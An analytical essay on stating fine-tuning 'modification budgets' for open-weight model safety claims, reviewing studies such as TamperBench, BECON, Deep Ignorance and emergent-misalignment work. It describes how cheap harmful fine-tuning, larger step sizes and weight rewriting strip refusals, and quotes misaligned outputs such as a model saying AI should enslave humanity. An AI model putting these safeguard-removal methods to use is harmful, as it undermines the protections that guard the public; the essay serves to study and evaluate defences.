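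It is unclear whether collecting harmful data would slow an attacker down. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough of it, and Casper and colleagues leave the question open. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the aligned model supplied the examples. The claim should also state whether whoever modifies the model may use outside material. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help, including stronger models, because it would have made it hard to tell how much of the resulting risk came from the model being modified.

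Access determines which modifications belong in the set A, so it isn't really a quantity. Someone with the weights can fine-tune, edit, prune or merge them, while a customer of a fine-tuning service can only submit examples. Testing a claim through such a service provides almost no evidence about what would happen if the same weights leaked.

Tse and colleagues divide attackers by skill and resources into four tiers:

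- ordinary users, who rely on existing tools and published tricks and don't change the weights
- skilled developers, with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams, who can fine-tune the whole model and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and compute compare with a developer's own

For an open-weight model, skill protects only until somebody in the third or fourth tier publishes an altered copy.

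The budget should count every attempt, unless a recipe is already public, in which case one attempt may be enough. The number of attempts is easy to forget because published results usually describe the attempt that worked. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of breaking the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 40 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. *TamperBench* allows 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model in its main comparison and keeps the worst result. Someone with the weights on their own disk can fail 39 times unnoticed, but a customer of a fine-tuning service might lose the account after the third attempt.

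A rough dollar figure helps a reader who has no feeling for 10¹⁷ operations, but it should accompany the parts of the budget rather than replace them, because the conversion loses information. A hundred dollars might buy a day of computing for an amateur who doesn't know what to do with it, or an hour of work from an expert who does. The figure also goes out of date. If the price of computing halves, so does the dollar budget that the model withstands, even though its weights haven't changed. Adding up the parts also hides which of them was holding the attacker back. A model that is protected only because harmful data is scarce loses that protection when somebody posts a dataset, but a dollar figure from the month before would still look reassuring. Wei calls compute an imperfect but convenient measure, and the same seems true of money.

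### Attackers and ordinary customers

H(B) describes the worst that anyone could do. That is the right quantity for an open-weight model with a dangerous capability, because one determined attacker is enough. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals has a different worry, which is how likely its training is to spoil the refusals by accident. For that, the evaluator needs an average over ordinary updates:

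average harmfulness = the expected value of h(m(M)) when m is drawn from a distribution D of ordinary updates

D is the hard part to specify, because somebody has to decide what ordinary customers do with a model. A developer could make the average look better by filling D with mild updates. The average can also fall with more training, since the updates in D aren't chosen to stop at the worst moment.

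The two kinds of claim can give opposite impressions of the same defence. *TamperBench* reports the worst score over all attacks, the average over malicious attacks, and the average over harmless fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a defence called CRL lowered the harmless average from 0.35 to 0.26, a real improvement for the company with the manuals. The malicious average stayed at 0.85, and the worst score fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. The harmless average isn't a true average over customers, though, because for each kind of harmless fine-tuning *TamperBench* used the settings that did the most damage.

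An average can also be low even when a few updates make the model very harmful. If 99 out of 100 updates leave harmfulness at 0.02 and one raises it to 0.90, the average is about 0.03, below a threshold of 0.10. At that rate, a service with 10,000 customers, each with one updated model, would host about 100 harmful models. It is better to state the share of updates that cross the threshold, which here is 1%.

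### A pass mark or a curve

A developer can report whether H(B) is below φ at one budget, or can show how harmfulness changes as the budget grows. *Risk Under Pressure* argues in detail for the second approach, though only for prompt attacks. An attacker tries to get a harmful answer within a limited number of queries, at most ten. For each limit, the researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded and the attacker's average compute, measured in arithmetic operations. They plotted the success rate against compute to get a "risk-compute curve", and summarised each curve by the compute at which half the attempts succeed and by the average risk gained per unit of compute.

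Which of two models is harder to break can depend on the attacker's compute budget. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, using an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The ordinary version was harder to break at low compute but easier at higher compute. After ten queries, the attack had succeeded in 98% of attempts on the ordinary version and 75% on the safety-trained one. A pass mark set at a low budget would therefore have favoured the ordinary version, even though a persistent attacker breaks it more often.

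However, each curve applies to only one kind of attack. The safety-trained version did worse than the ordinary version at every level of compute when the attack used the model's gradients. After ten queries, this attack had succeeded in 67% of attempts on the safety-trained version and 36% of attempts on the ordinary one.

The same comparison lists the compute needed to break the ordinary version half the time as ∞, which means only that ten queries weren't enough. A reader who took the symbol literally would mistake weak resistance for strong resistance.

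The idea carries over to fine-tuning if the horizontal axis shows the total cost of producing the modified model, rather than the cost per answer. An attacker who uses prompts may have to pay again for each new request, but one who retrains the model pays once, and afterwards a harmful answer costs no more than a harmless one. Cost per answer would therefore make retraining look cheaper the more the attacker used the model.

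Wei gives a legal reason to prefer curves. Courts in United States negligence cases consider whether a risk was foreseeable, and a curve may help them judge this better than a single value because it shows how easy a harmful modification is to make. Curves also let readers apply their own thresholds, as with the invented model above.

A developer who publishes only a curve of results across budgets can decide afterwards that its most flattering part is the one that matters. Committing to a threshold and a budget before testing would prevent this, and publishing the curve as well would show the results at other budgets.

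### Codes, chips and safes

Other fields have long rated security by the effort needed to defeat it. Cryptographers use the term "work factor", which *Risk Under Pressure* defines as the computational effort an adversary needs to breach a system. Concrete security is a more exact version, in which a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who computes for at most t steps can break it with probability greater than ε. For instance, an attacker who guesses 2⁸⁰ keys has a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance, about one in 280 trillion, of finding a particular 128-bit key.

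A budget-indexed claim has the same form, with B in place of t and φ in place of ε, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A cryptographic proof covers every attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as some mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has found a comparable assumption from which to derive a useful budget for a language model's refusals.

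Product certification is a closer match, because it also relies on testing. Under the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators judge each product against an attacker with a stated "attack potential". At one level of assurance, the evaluator checks only that the product resists attackers with Basic potential. If an attack would require more than that, the evaluator doesn't fail the product for it, but reports it as a "residual vulnerability", along with the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it would take.

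The evaluator scores each of these factors in points. In a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, time ranges from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months, and expertise from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert. The points combine the factors into one rating, much as dollars would, but the evaluator must also report each factor separately.

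FMV, the Swedish agency that houses the country's certification body, lists the levels of attack potential as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. It asks evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only one level above the one they tested, because they are unlikely to notice very difficult attacks. A certificate therefore gives no information about stronger attackers, and a buyer shouldn't take the absence of reported vulnerabilities as evidence that the product would resist them.

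The scoring for smartcards rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. This would suit open-weight models well, because a single budget figure can't convey both. A laboratory might need months and several experts to work out how to break a chip, but a competent technician can then break the next one in a day. For a language model, finding the attack might take a professional team a month, and repeating it might mean downloading a file.

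Burglary ratings for safes are the plainest of the three. A bulletin from UL (2009), the American testing organisation, lists ten classes of burglary-resistant safe. A TL-30 safe resists tools for 30 minutes, a TRTL-30 resists torches as well, and the suffix X6 means the testers attacked the body as well as the door. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the testers study the blueprints beforehand, and they succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. The ratings specify the tools, the time, the access and what counts as getting in, without claiming that any safe is burglar-proof.

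The minutes are "net working time", which Safe and Vault Store explains as the time when a tool is touching the safe. A real burglary takes much longer, because burglars stop, change tools and listen for noises. Counting only the training steps of a successful attack also understates the time it took, since it omits the days spent on failed attempts.

European standards for safes combine a burglar's time and tools into a single score, measured in "resistance units". Nauta's *Burglar resistant safes* describes how insurers then assign a cash value to each class of safe. AI models have no equivalent of that last step yet. A safe only has to resist burglars who would think its contents worth the effort, and by the same logic a model's modification budget should depend on how much harm its capabilities could do.

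The comparison with safes fails in one respect, because a burglar who opens one TL-30 safe still has to put the full effort into the next, while someone who alters a model can share the altered copy.

### Which attacker should the claim assume?

The choice of B depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some studies have tested defences against one pass over about 10,000 harmful samples. Critics call this a tiny attack. They suggest that the open-source community could spend a million dollars or more unlocking a popular model, and that a hostile state might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

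These attackers have very different budgets. Under the invented example's assumptions, one pass over 10,000 samples takes ten minutes of computing and costs about 75 cents, so an attacker with a million dollars could afford more than a million passes.

But the share of the original training that a million dollars would cover varies by model. By the same method, training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $2.25 million in computing. The open-source community's $1 million would cover 44% of that, which is more than the one-third share at which the European Commission would treat the result as somebody else's model. The state with 1% would have only $22,500. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the cost would be roughly $310 million, and the state's 1% would be about $3 million, three times the open-source community's budget. Since which attacker has more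 money depends on the model's training cost, a developer should state the budget both as an absolute amount and as a share of the original training.

Defenders of the research reply that someone who can train a comparable model from scratch has no need to attack this one, so no safeguard in the weights could matter to them. Rosati and colleagues leave such attackers to controls on computing power. Each increase in the cost of an attack could deter some attackers with fewer resources. If governments could one day detect very large training runs, a defence that forced attackers to use that much compute would also make them detectable.

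The reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify a claim based on a 75-cent test. Such a test might support a claim about accidents if the data resembled what customers really use, but not one about attackers, since most of them can spend more than 75 cents.

Assuming a very strong attacker also has a drawback, because every current model would probably fail. That result would be true, but it would not help anyone choose between a model that fails after ten steps and one that fails after ten thousand. As a compromise based on the Common Criteria's levels of attacker, a developer could test against several reference attackers, perhaps one for each tier in Tse and colleagues' list, and report the level at which the safeguards failed.

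For the decision to release a model's weights, though, the budget should be that of the strongest attacker who would be willing to publish the altered model, not that of the typical user, because one person can remove the safeguards for everybody. A foreign intelligence service might have an enormous budget but keep its version to itself, while a group of hobbyists with a few thousand dollars would post theirs right away. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune or even to run. Fewer people could therefore alter those models or use an altered copy once someone had shared it.

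## How much retraining do safe dispositions survive?

Safety training has had a reputation for fragility since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues spent $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they measured the damage by collecting 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and having GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% before the fine-tuning to 88.8% after it. Using a hundred examples instead of ten raised the share only slightly more, to 91.8%.

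Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, was slightly more resistant. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50%, and fine-tuning on a hundred raised it to 80%. But the ten-example run took only five training steps, whereas developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach models to behave safely.

At least in open-weight models, safe dispositions survive barely more retraining now than they did in those two models, even though both are obsolete and developers have had three years to build sturdier safeguards.

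### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning of the sort a company might do for its own purposes. Six train the model on harmful data in different ways. The last changes the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

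The result for each of the 189 pairings of model and tampering method is the most harmful one from 40 trials, excluding any version that lost more than 10% of its original score on the general test. For example, a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, the test that Thinking Machines used on Inkling, but here a higher score means more harmful answers. Another language model judges whether the model complied with each request and how specific and convincing its answer was. These judgements combine into a score from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.80 might have complied with every request but been a bit vague, so the score isn't the percentage of requests it complied with.

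All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ran from 0.86 to 0.90. An attacker doesn't seem to need the best method, since the most effective kind of harmful training averaged 0.84 across all the models and the least effective averaged 0.76.

These figures are scores after tampering, and some models already scored fairly high before it. Mistral 7B Instruct went from 0.64 to 0.90. The score also reflects both a model's willingness to give harmful answers and its competence at giving them, and only a change in willingness is a change in disposition. After tampering, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama models scored higher than the base models, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. They refused about as often as the base models, but their harmful answers were better.

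Scores also depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced their first judge with a small model trained to imitate such ratings, Qwen3-4B's average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The broad pattern stayed the same, but a model could pass a harm threshold of 0.70 with one judge and fail it with the other, so a claim tied to a modification budget has to specify which judge was used.

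All 21 models are small by current standards, so the researchers also tried two larger ones, with 30 trials per attack. Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93 after a type of harmful fine-tuning that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. After a second attack, the two Qwen models reached 0.88 and 0.89. Larger size gave no protection in these tests, but one or two attacks on two models can't show whether the same is true of models ten times as large.

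Models with defences didn't do much better. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other research groups had already hardened. Only two of these, CRL and TAR, showed even a partial improvement, and TAR lost more than half of its general ability in the process. Some of that loss arose because TAR often wrote out an answer when the test required a letter, but regrading its answers raised its score only from 18% to 24%, still far below the other hardened versions.

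The researchers then applied seven published defences themselves, to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attackers could still push average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. The seventh, the researchers' own version of TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. This fits with the trouble other researchers have had replicating the results of individual defences.

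### One model at two budgets

A defender could object that these tests used each defence's default settings, and that its inventors had weaker attackers in mind. A further experiment tested both points, and it also shows why a safety claim needs a modification budget.

This test used the weakened attack, limited to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The researchers searched within those limits for the settings that most damaged an undefended model, and tuned the defence to withstand them. They then attacked the defended model, with a new search for the most damaging weakened and full-strength attacks.

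Side by side, the harmfulness scores for Qwen3-8B with and without Booster look like this:

| | Weak attack | Full-strength attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Tuned Booster | 0.07 | 0.82 or above |

Suppose the harm threshold is 0.10. The developer of the defended model could truthfully say that the model stayed below the threshold at the weak budget in every search the researchers ran, and a critic could truthfully say that the same file exceeded the threshold eightfold at the strong budget. If both left out the budget, they would appear to contradict each other, and a reader couldn't tell who was right.

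A company that hosts fine-tuning could enforce something like the weak budget by limiting the length of training and screening the data, but nobody can enforce it on a person who has downloaded the weights.

The experiment's two budgets differ in both training length and the share of harmful data, so it's hard to say which limit protected the model. The weak attack may also be stronger than it sounds. If each step processed 32 examples, 64 steps would cover 2,048 examples, about 41 of them harmful. That is about four times as many harmful examples as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023, although they didn't mix theirs with harmless ones.

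The results were also most favorable on Qwen3-8B. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, the tuned Booster lowered harmfulness under the weak attack only from 0.56 to 0.41. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. Both models would fail a threshold of 0.10 even at the weak budget.

### Slowing harmful training down

A defence that can't stop a determined attacker might still slow the attack. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) developed such a defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*.

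Training is like walking downhill, where height is the model's error on the new data. An attacker who trains on harmful examples is walking towards weights that reproduce them. Earlier researchers had tried to slow the attacker by reshaping the ground into a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Large steps overshoot and land on the opposite side, while small ones make little progress along the floor. The "condition number" in the title is the ratio of the valley's sharpest curvature to its gentlest.

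Nguyen and colleagues showed that an uneven loss surface isn't enough, because an attacker can still make fast progress if the loss is steep at the released weights. Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the loss around those weights, so that each step of harmful training achieves little.

They tested the two parts separately and together on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. With ordinary safety training, a classifier flagged 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to malicious prompts as harmful. Reshaping the valley reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the ground to 10.4%, and doing both to 3.7%.

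The harder test was for open-weight release, where the attacker can train on nothing but harmful data. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through that data, for BECON and two older defences:

| Passes through the data | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 16.3 | 50.6 |
| 20 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 54.5 |
| 50 | 50.2 | 43.4 | 55.1 |
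| 100 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 54.9 |

BECON meets a 10% harm threshold after 10 passes of harmful fine-tuning but not after 20. After 100 passes, all three defences perform about the same. The best defence also depends on the budget, since BECON is far ahead at 5 passes but RepNoise is ahead at 20 and 50. Nguyen and colleagues themselves conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

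Another of their results is more worrying for anyone stating a budget in passes or steps. When they kept the five passes but made each training step five times larger, BECON's figure rose from 1.0% to 34.3%. Larger steps take no extra time, money or data. So a claim that a model withstands five passes is supported only for the step sizes tested, and an evaluator has to let the attacker choose the step size.

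The mathematics behind the method assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface and an attacker who uses all the data at every step. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the theory explains the approach but can't guarantee a modification budget. The protection also lowered the model's score on one science test from 76.3% to 71.7%, and the protected model learned school mathematics slightly less well from harmless fine-tuning.

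Slowing attackers down mostly affects the first one to alter a public model, since others can download the result. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common method to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. The maker of one program for altering models said that models altered with it had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

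### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

All the defences in *TamperBench* try to preserve a model's refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to ensure that the model had no dangerous knowledge to withhold, and this protection was much more durable.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. To filter the training documents, they first used a simple program to search for terms common in papers on biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was between 8% and 9% of the documents. In the milder version, a small language model rechecked documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

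The researchers tested the models with biology exam questions that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some models can guess the right option in such exams without reading the question, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option exam. So the researchers removed the questions that were easy to guess and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge didn't suffer.

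Then the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology for 10,000 steps, and the models resisted the training throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models also remained ignorant of the biology after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which tested whether tampering could undo the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

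The attack's 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two processors. At the invented example's rate of $4.50 an hour per processor, that would cost about $150, or somewhat more because these processors were a newer type. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much training as the model originally received. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is a large budget, and they point out that somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

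O'Brien and colleagues think data is the more likely obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 creating the exam and the accompanying documents, which cover only the harmless stand-in. Gathering good material on real weapons could be harder. If so, a claim about a filtered model should put the data limit first, and the number of steps hardly matters. But O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

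The researchers also tested what happens when an attacker supplies the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but every defence failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Training the models on false biology also failed as a defence, and often increased their knowledge of real biology.

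The most durable safeguard here, filtering the training data, limits what a model knows and doesn't give it a safe disposition. A filtered model has no tendency to refuse questions about biology, so it may try to help and get the answer wrong.

Filtering doesn't seem to produce durable good behaviour, either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that filtering protects against relearning scientific knowledge better because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or eager to comply without knowing anything in particular. This fits the results, and if it is right, a budget of 10,000 steps for missing knowledge gives no reason to expect a similar budget for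 refusals.

The evidence comes from fairly weak models with 6.9 billion parameters that had not had the usual training to follow instructions. *TamperBench* did not include models of this kind, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

### Retraining with no attacker

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it harmful. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca. Nobody had designed these models to fail, unlike the ones Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile.

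In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning became noticeably more likely to succeed than other requests, so an average over all categories would understate the damage for some customers.

Careless fine-tuning settings increased harmfulness further. Mixing 250 refusal examples into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 lowered it no further (22.1%). Harmless fine-tuning still raises harmfulness in the newer models that *TamperBench* covers, though by less than an attack does.

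Narrow training can also accidentally change a model's behaviour well outside the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary of the study in Japanese, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned this way gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model might reply that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment".

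OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in any of several subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained to give bad advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank. OpenAI's researchers traced the effect to a pattern in the model's activations that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

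*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the problem concentrated in very large models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. This is useful for setting a modification budget, because the amount of training a customer needs can be smaller than the amount that causes misalignment.

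The effect can also defeat a safeguard that seemed to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that holds back the internal features behind emergent misalignment. It worked well for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment came back with longer training. Follow-up tests suggest that it came back through internal mechanisms other than the blocked features.

An evaluator who looked only at refusals might miss all of this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a version of Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but StrongREJECT showed no strong sign of a problem because the model's answers to harmful questions had hardly changed. A claim about refusals could therefore be true of such a model, so the measure h in a budget-indexed claim has to fit the disposition that the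 claim is about.

### Do bad dispositions need a budget too?

If light retraining can remove a good disposition, it might also remove a bad one. OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, its misalignment score was zero.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller models. Misalignment dropped sharply within a few steps of training on harmless data, however long the bad training had lasted. Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests of a single type, either harassment or illegal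 acts. The model became safer in every category, including those deliberately kept out of the training data.

The idea that refusals are only a mask would look stronger if good behaviour were much easier to remove than to restore. These results don't show much of a difference either way. One team used ten examples to remove good behaviour and another used 120 to restore it, but they worked with different models and different behaviours, and neither was looking for the smallest number that would work.

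Some of the evidence for easy repair is also weaker than it first looked. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model initially recovered after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and stayed well behaved when they tried to corrupt it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could corrupt the repaired model again.

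The test of answer length covered only one model, and it's unclear whether length affected OpenAI's result. Still, the finding is a good reason to be suspicious of any budget stated as a number of examples. One possible explanation is that a long answer contains more to learn from, in which case 40 long examples amount to more training than 40 short ones.

Even so, a claim that a model has a bad disposition seems incomplete without some idea of how much training would remove it. A company that discovers its model giving dangerous advice will want to know whether it needs an afternoon of fine-tuning or a new model. In the earlier notation, the relevant quantity is

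R(B) = the minimum of h(m(M)), over every m in A with cost(m) ≤ B and u(m(M)) ≥ (1 − δ) × u(M)

This is the lowest harmfulness that anyone can reach within the budget while keeping the model useful. It replaces the maximum in H(B) with a minimum, which makes it much easier to support with evidence. A developer can show that a model is repairable within a budget by finding one repair that works, but showing that it stays safe within that budget requires ruling out every attack.

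The two budgets also matter to different people. An attacker will look for a way to spoil a good model, but a bad model gets better only if its owner notices the problem and wants to fix it. So it would be perverse to call a misaligned model "fundamentally safe" because 120 examples could fix it, even though some researchers call a well-behaved model "fundamentally unsafe" because ten examples could spoil it. Repairing an open-weight model also doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

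A repair that takes little training may not last, either. The corrected models that Huang and colleagues tested soon reverted. OpenAI's 30 training steps reduced the misalignment score to zero, but the repaired model is a new checkpoint, and someone would have to attack it to find out how long the score stays at zero.

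## Can a measured budget be trusted?

If an evaluator spends $50 retraining a model and its refusals disappear, the evaluator has proved that removing them costs at most $50. If the refusals survive, the evaluator has proved much less, because someone with a better method might remove them for $5. Tests like this can therefore only put an upper limit on a safeguard's strength.

A model's true resistance, B*, is the smallest budget that pushes the worst reachable harmfulness, H(B), over the harm threshold φ. Every successful attack with cost c shows that B* ≤ c. Measured resistance is the cost of the cheapest attack that has worked so far, so it may overstate B*, and it falls as attackers find cheaper attacks. If testers break an unchanged model for $400 in January, $90 in March and $12 in June, B* was at most $12 throughout, because the $12 attack would have worked in January if anyone had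 thought of it.

A claim about a model's modification budget needs a date and a list of the attacks that the testers tried. "As of January, the cheapest of our nine attacks cost $400" is still true in June, whereas "This model costs $400 to break" was already false in January because a cheaper attack existed that the testers hadn't tried.

If every attack fails, the testers have a record of what didn't work but no estimate of B*. That record is still evidence, and it is stronger if the attackers were skilled, understood the defence and wanted to break it. People who test their own defence usually have the skill and understanding but not the desire to break it.

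Researchers learned this earlier from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a family of defences against them seemed strong because the tests were broken. By 2020, Tramèr and others were requiring testers to adapt their attacks to the defence. Researchers are now making the same correction for language models.

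An evaluator could allow for undiscovered attacks by dividing the measured budget by ten or a hundred, but nobody knows the right number. Estimating how much a model would help criminals poses a similar problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes its estimate as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and argues that this is better than no model. It also warns that very cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf".

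### What developers claim and what outsiders find

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred training steps. Attackers have repeatedly undone leading defences within dozens of steps.

Part of this gap may come from the units, since developers often count examples while Casper and colleagues give the outsiders' results in steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would process 9,600 examples. But units can't explain the gap for TAR, whose developers also counted in steps. They ran 28 attacks on a version meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge, and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) calls TAR the first method "robust under the rigorous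 red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran three of those attacks five times each with the developers' own code, changing only the random seed. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on a four-option biology exam, the score expected from guessing. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the original model without TAR. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the five runs, so the developers seem to have reported their results accurately. But an attacker can keep trying and use the best result.

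Qi and colleagues had similar results with RepNoise, whose developers had reported that a model defended this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original test always presented the training data in the same order. When the order was random, at two of the step sizes the most harmful of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model. Using different training software or slightly different settings also weakened both defences. TAR's developers had found that LoRA largely broke it, but they didn't stress this in their security claims.

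The format of the questions also affected the scores. TAR's first version scored at chance on the standard exam but above 45% when testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, so it still had much of the knowledge. The developers released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

Recent defences show the same pattern. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate against two such defences from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

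### The most durable safeguard, tested again

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have the largest budget in the evidence so far. They withstood 10,000 steps of training on the biology that had been filtered out of their training data. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that figure. Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on immunization, is the first author of both.

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested ten defences against relearning dangerous biology (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*). They varied the step size and counted the steps each model needed to score 60% on the exam.

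| Model | Steps to 60%, slowest setting | Steps to 60%, fastest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 93 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 30 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | not reached in 510 | 126 |

A developer who tested only the slowest setting could truthfully report that TAR withstood 510 steps, even though another setting broke it in 66. Filtering still did best, at 126 steps, but that is far fewer than 10,000.

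The two figures for filtering don't measure quite the same thing. The filtered model's starting score of 41%, which is well above chance, came from the original exam, not the versions that O'Brien and colleagues had made harder to guess. So some of the difference between 41% and 60% may reflect better guessing.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) raises a more basic problem. A model can have many versions that give identical answers but learn at different speeds, as the two-weight models A and B do. Someone who has the weights can switch to a faster version before training starts, with little computing and no extra data.

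After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rewriting the filtered model brought it to 69.3%, which erased the gap. Rewriting could also slow learning. A slowed version of the unfiltered model needed 225 steps to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the original filtered model.

They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once testers take this into account. That seems too strong. They tried one basic training method, with three runs per model, for far fewer than 10,000 steps. On exam questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the gap may remain.

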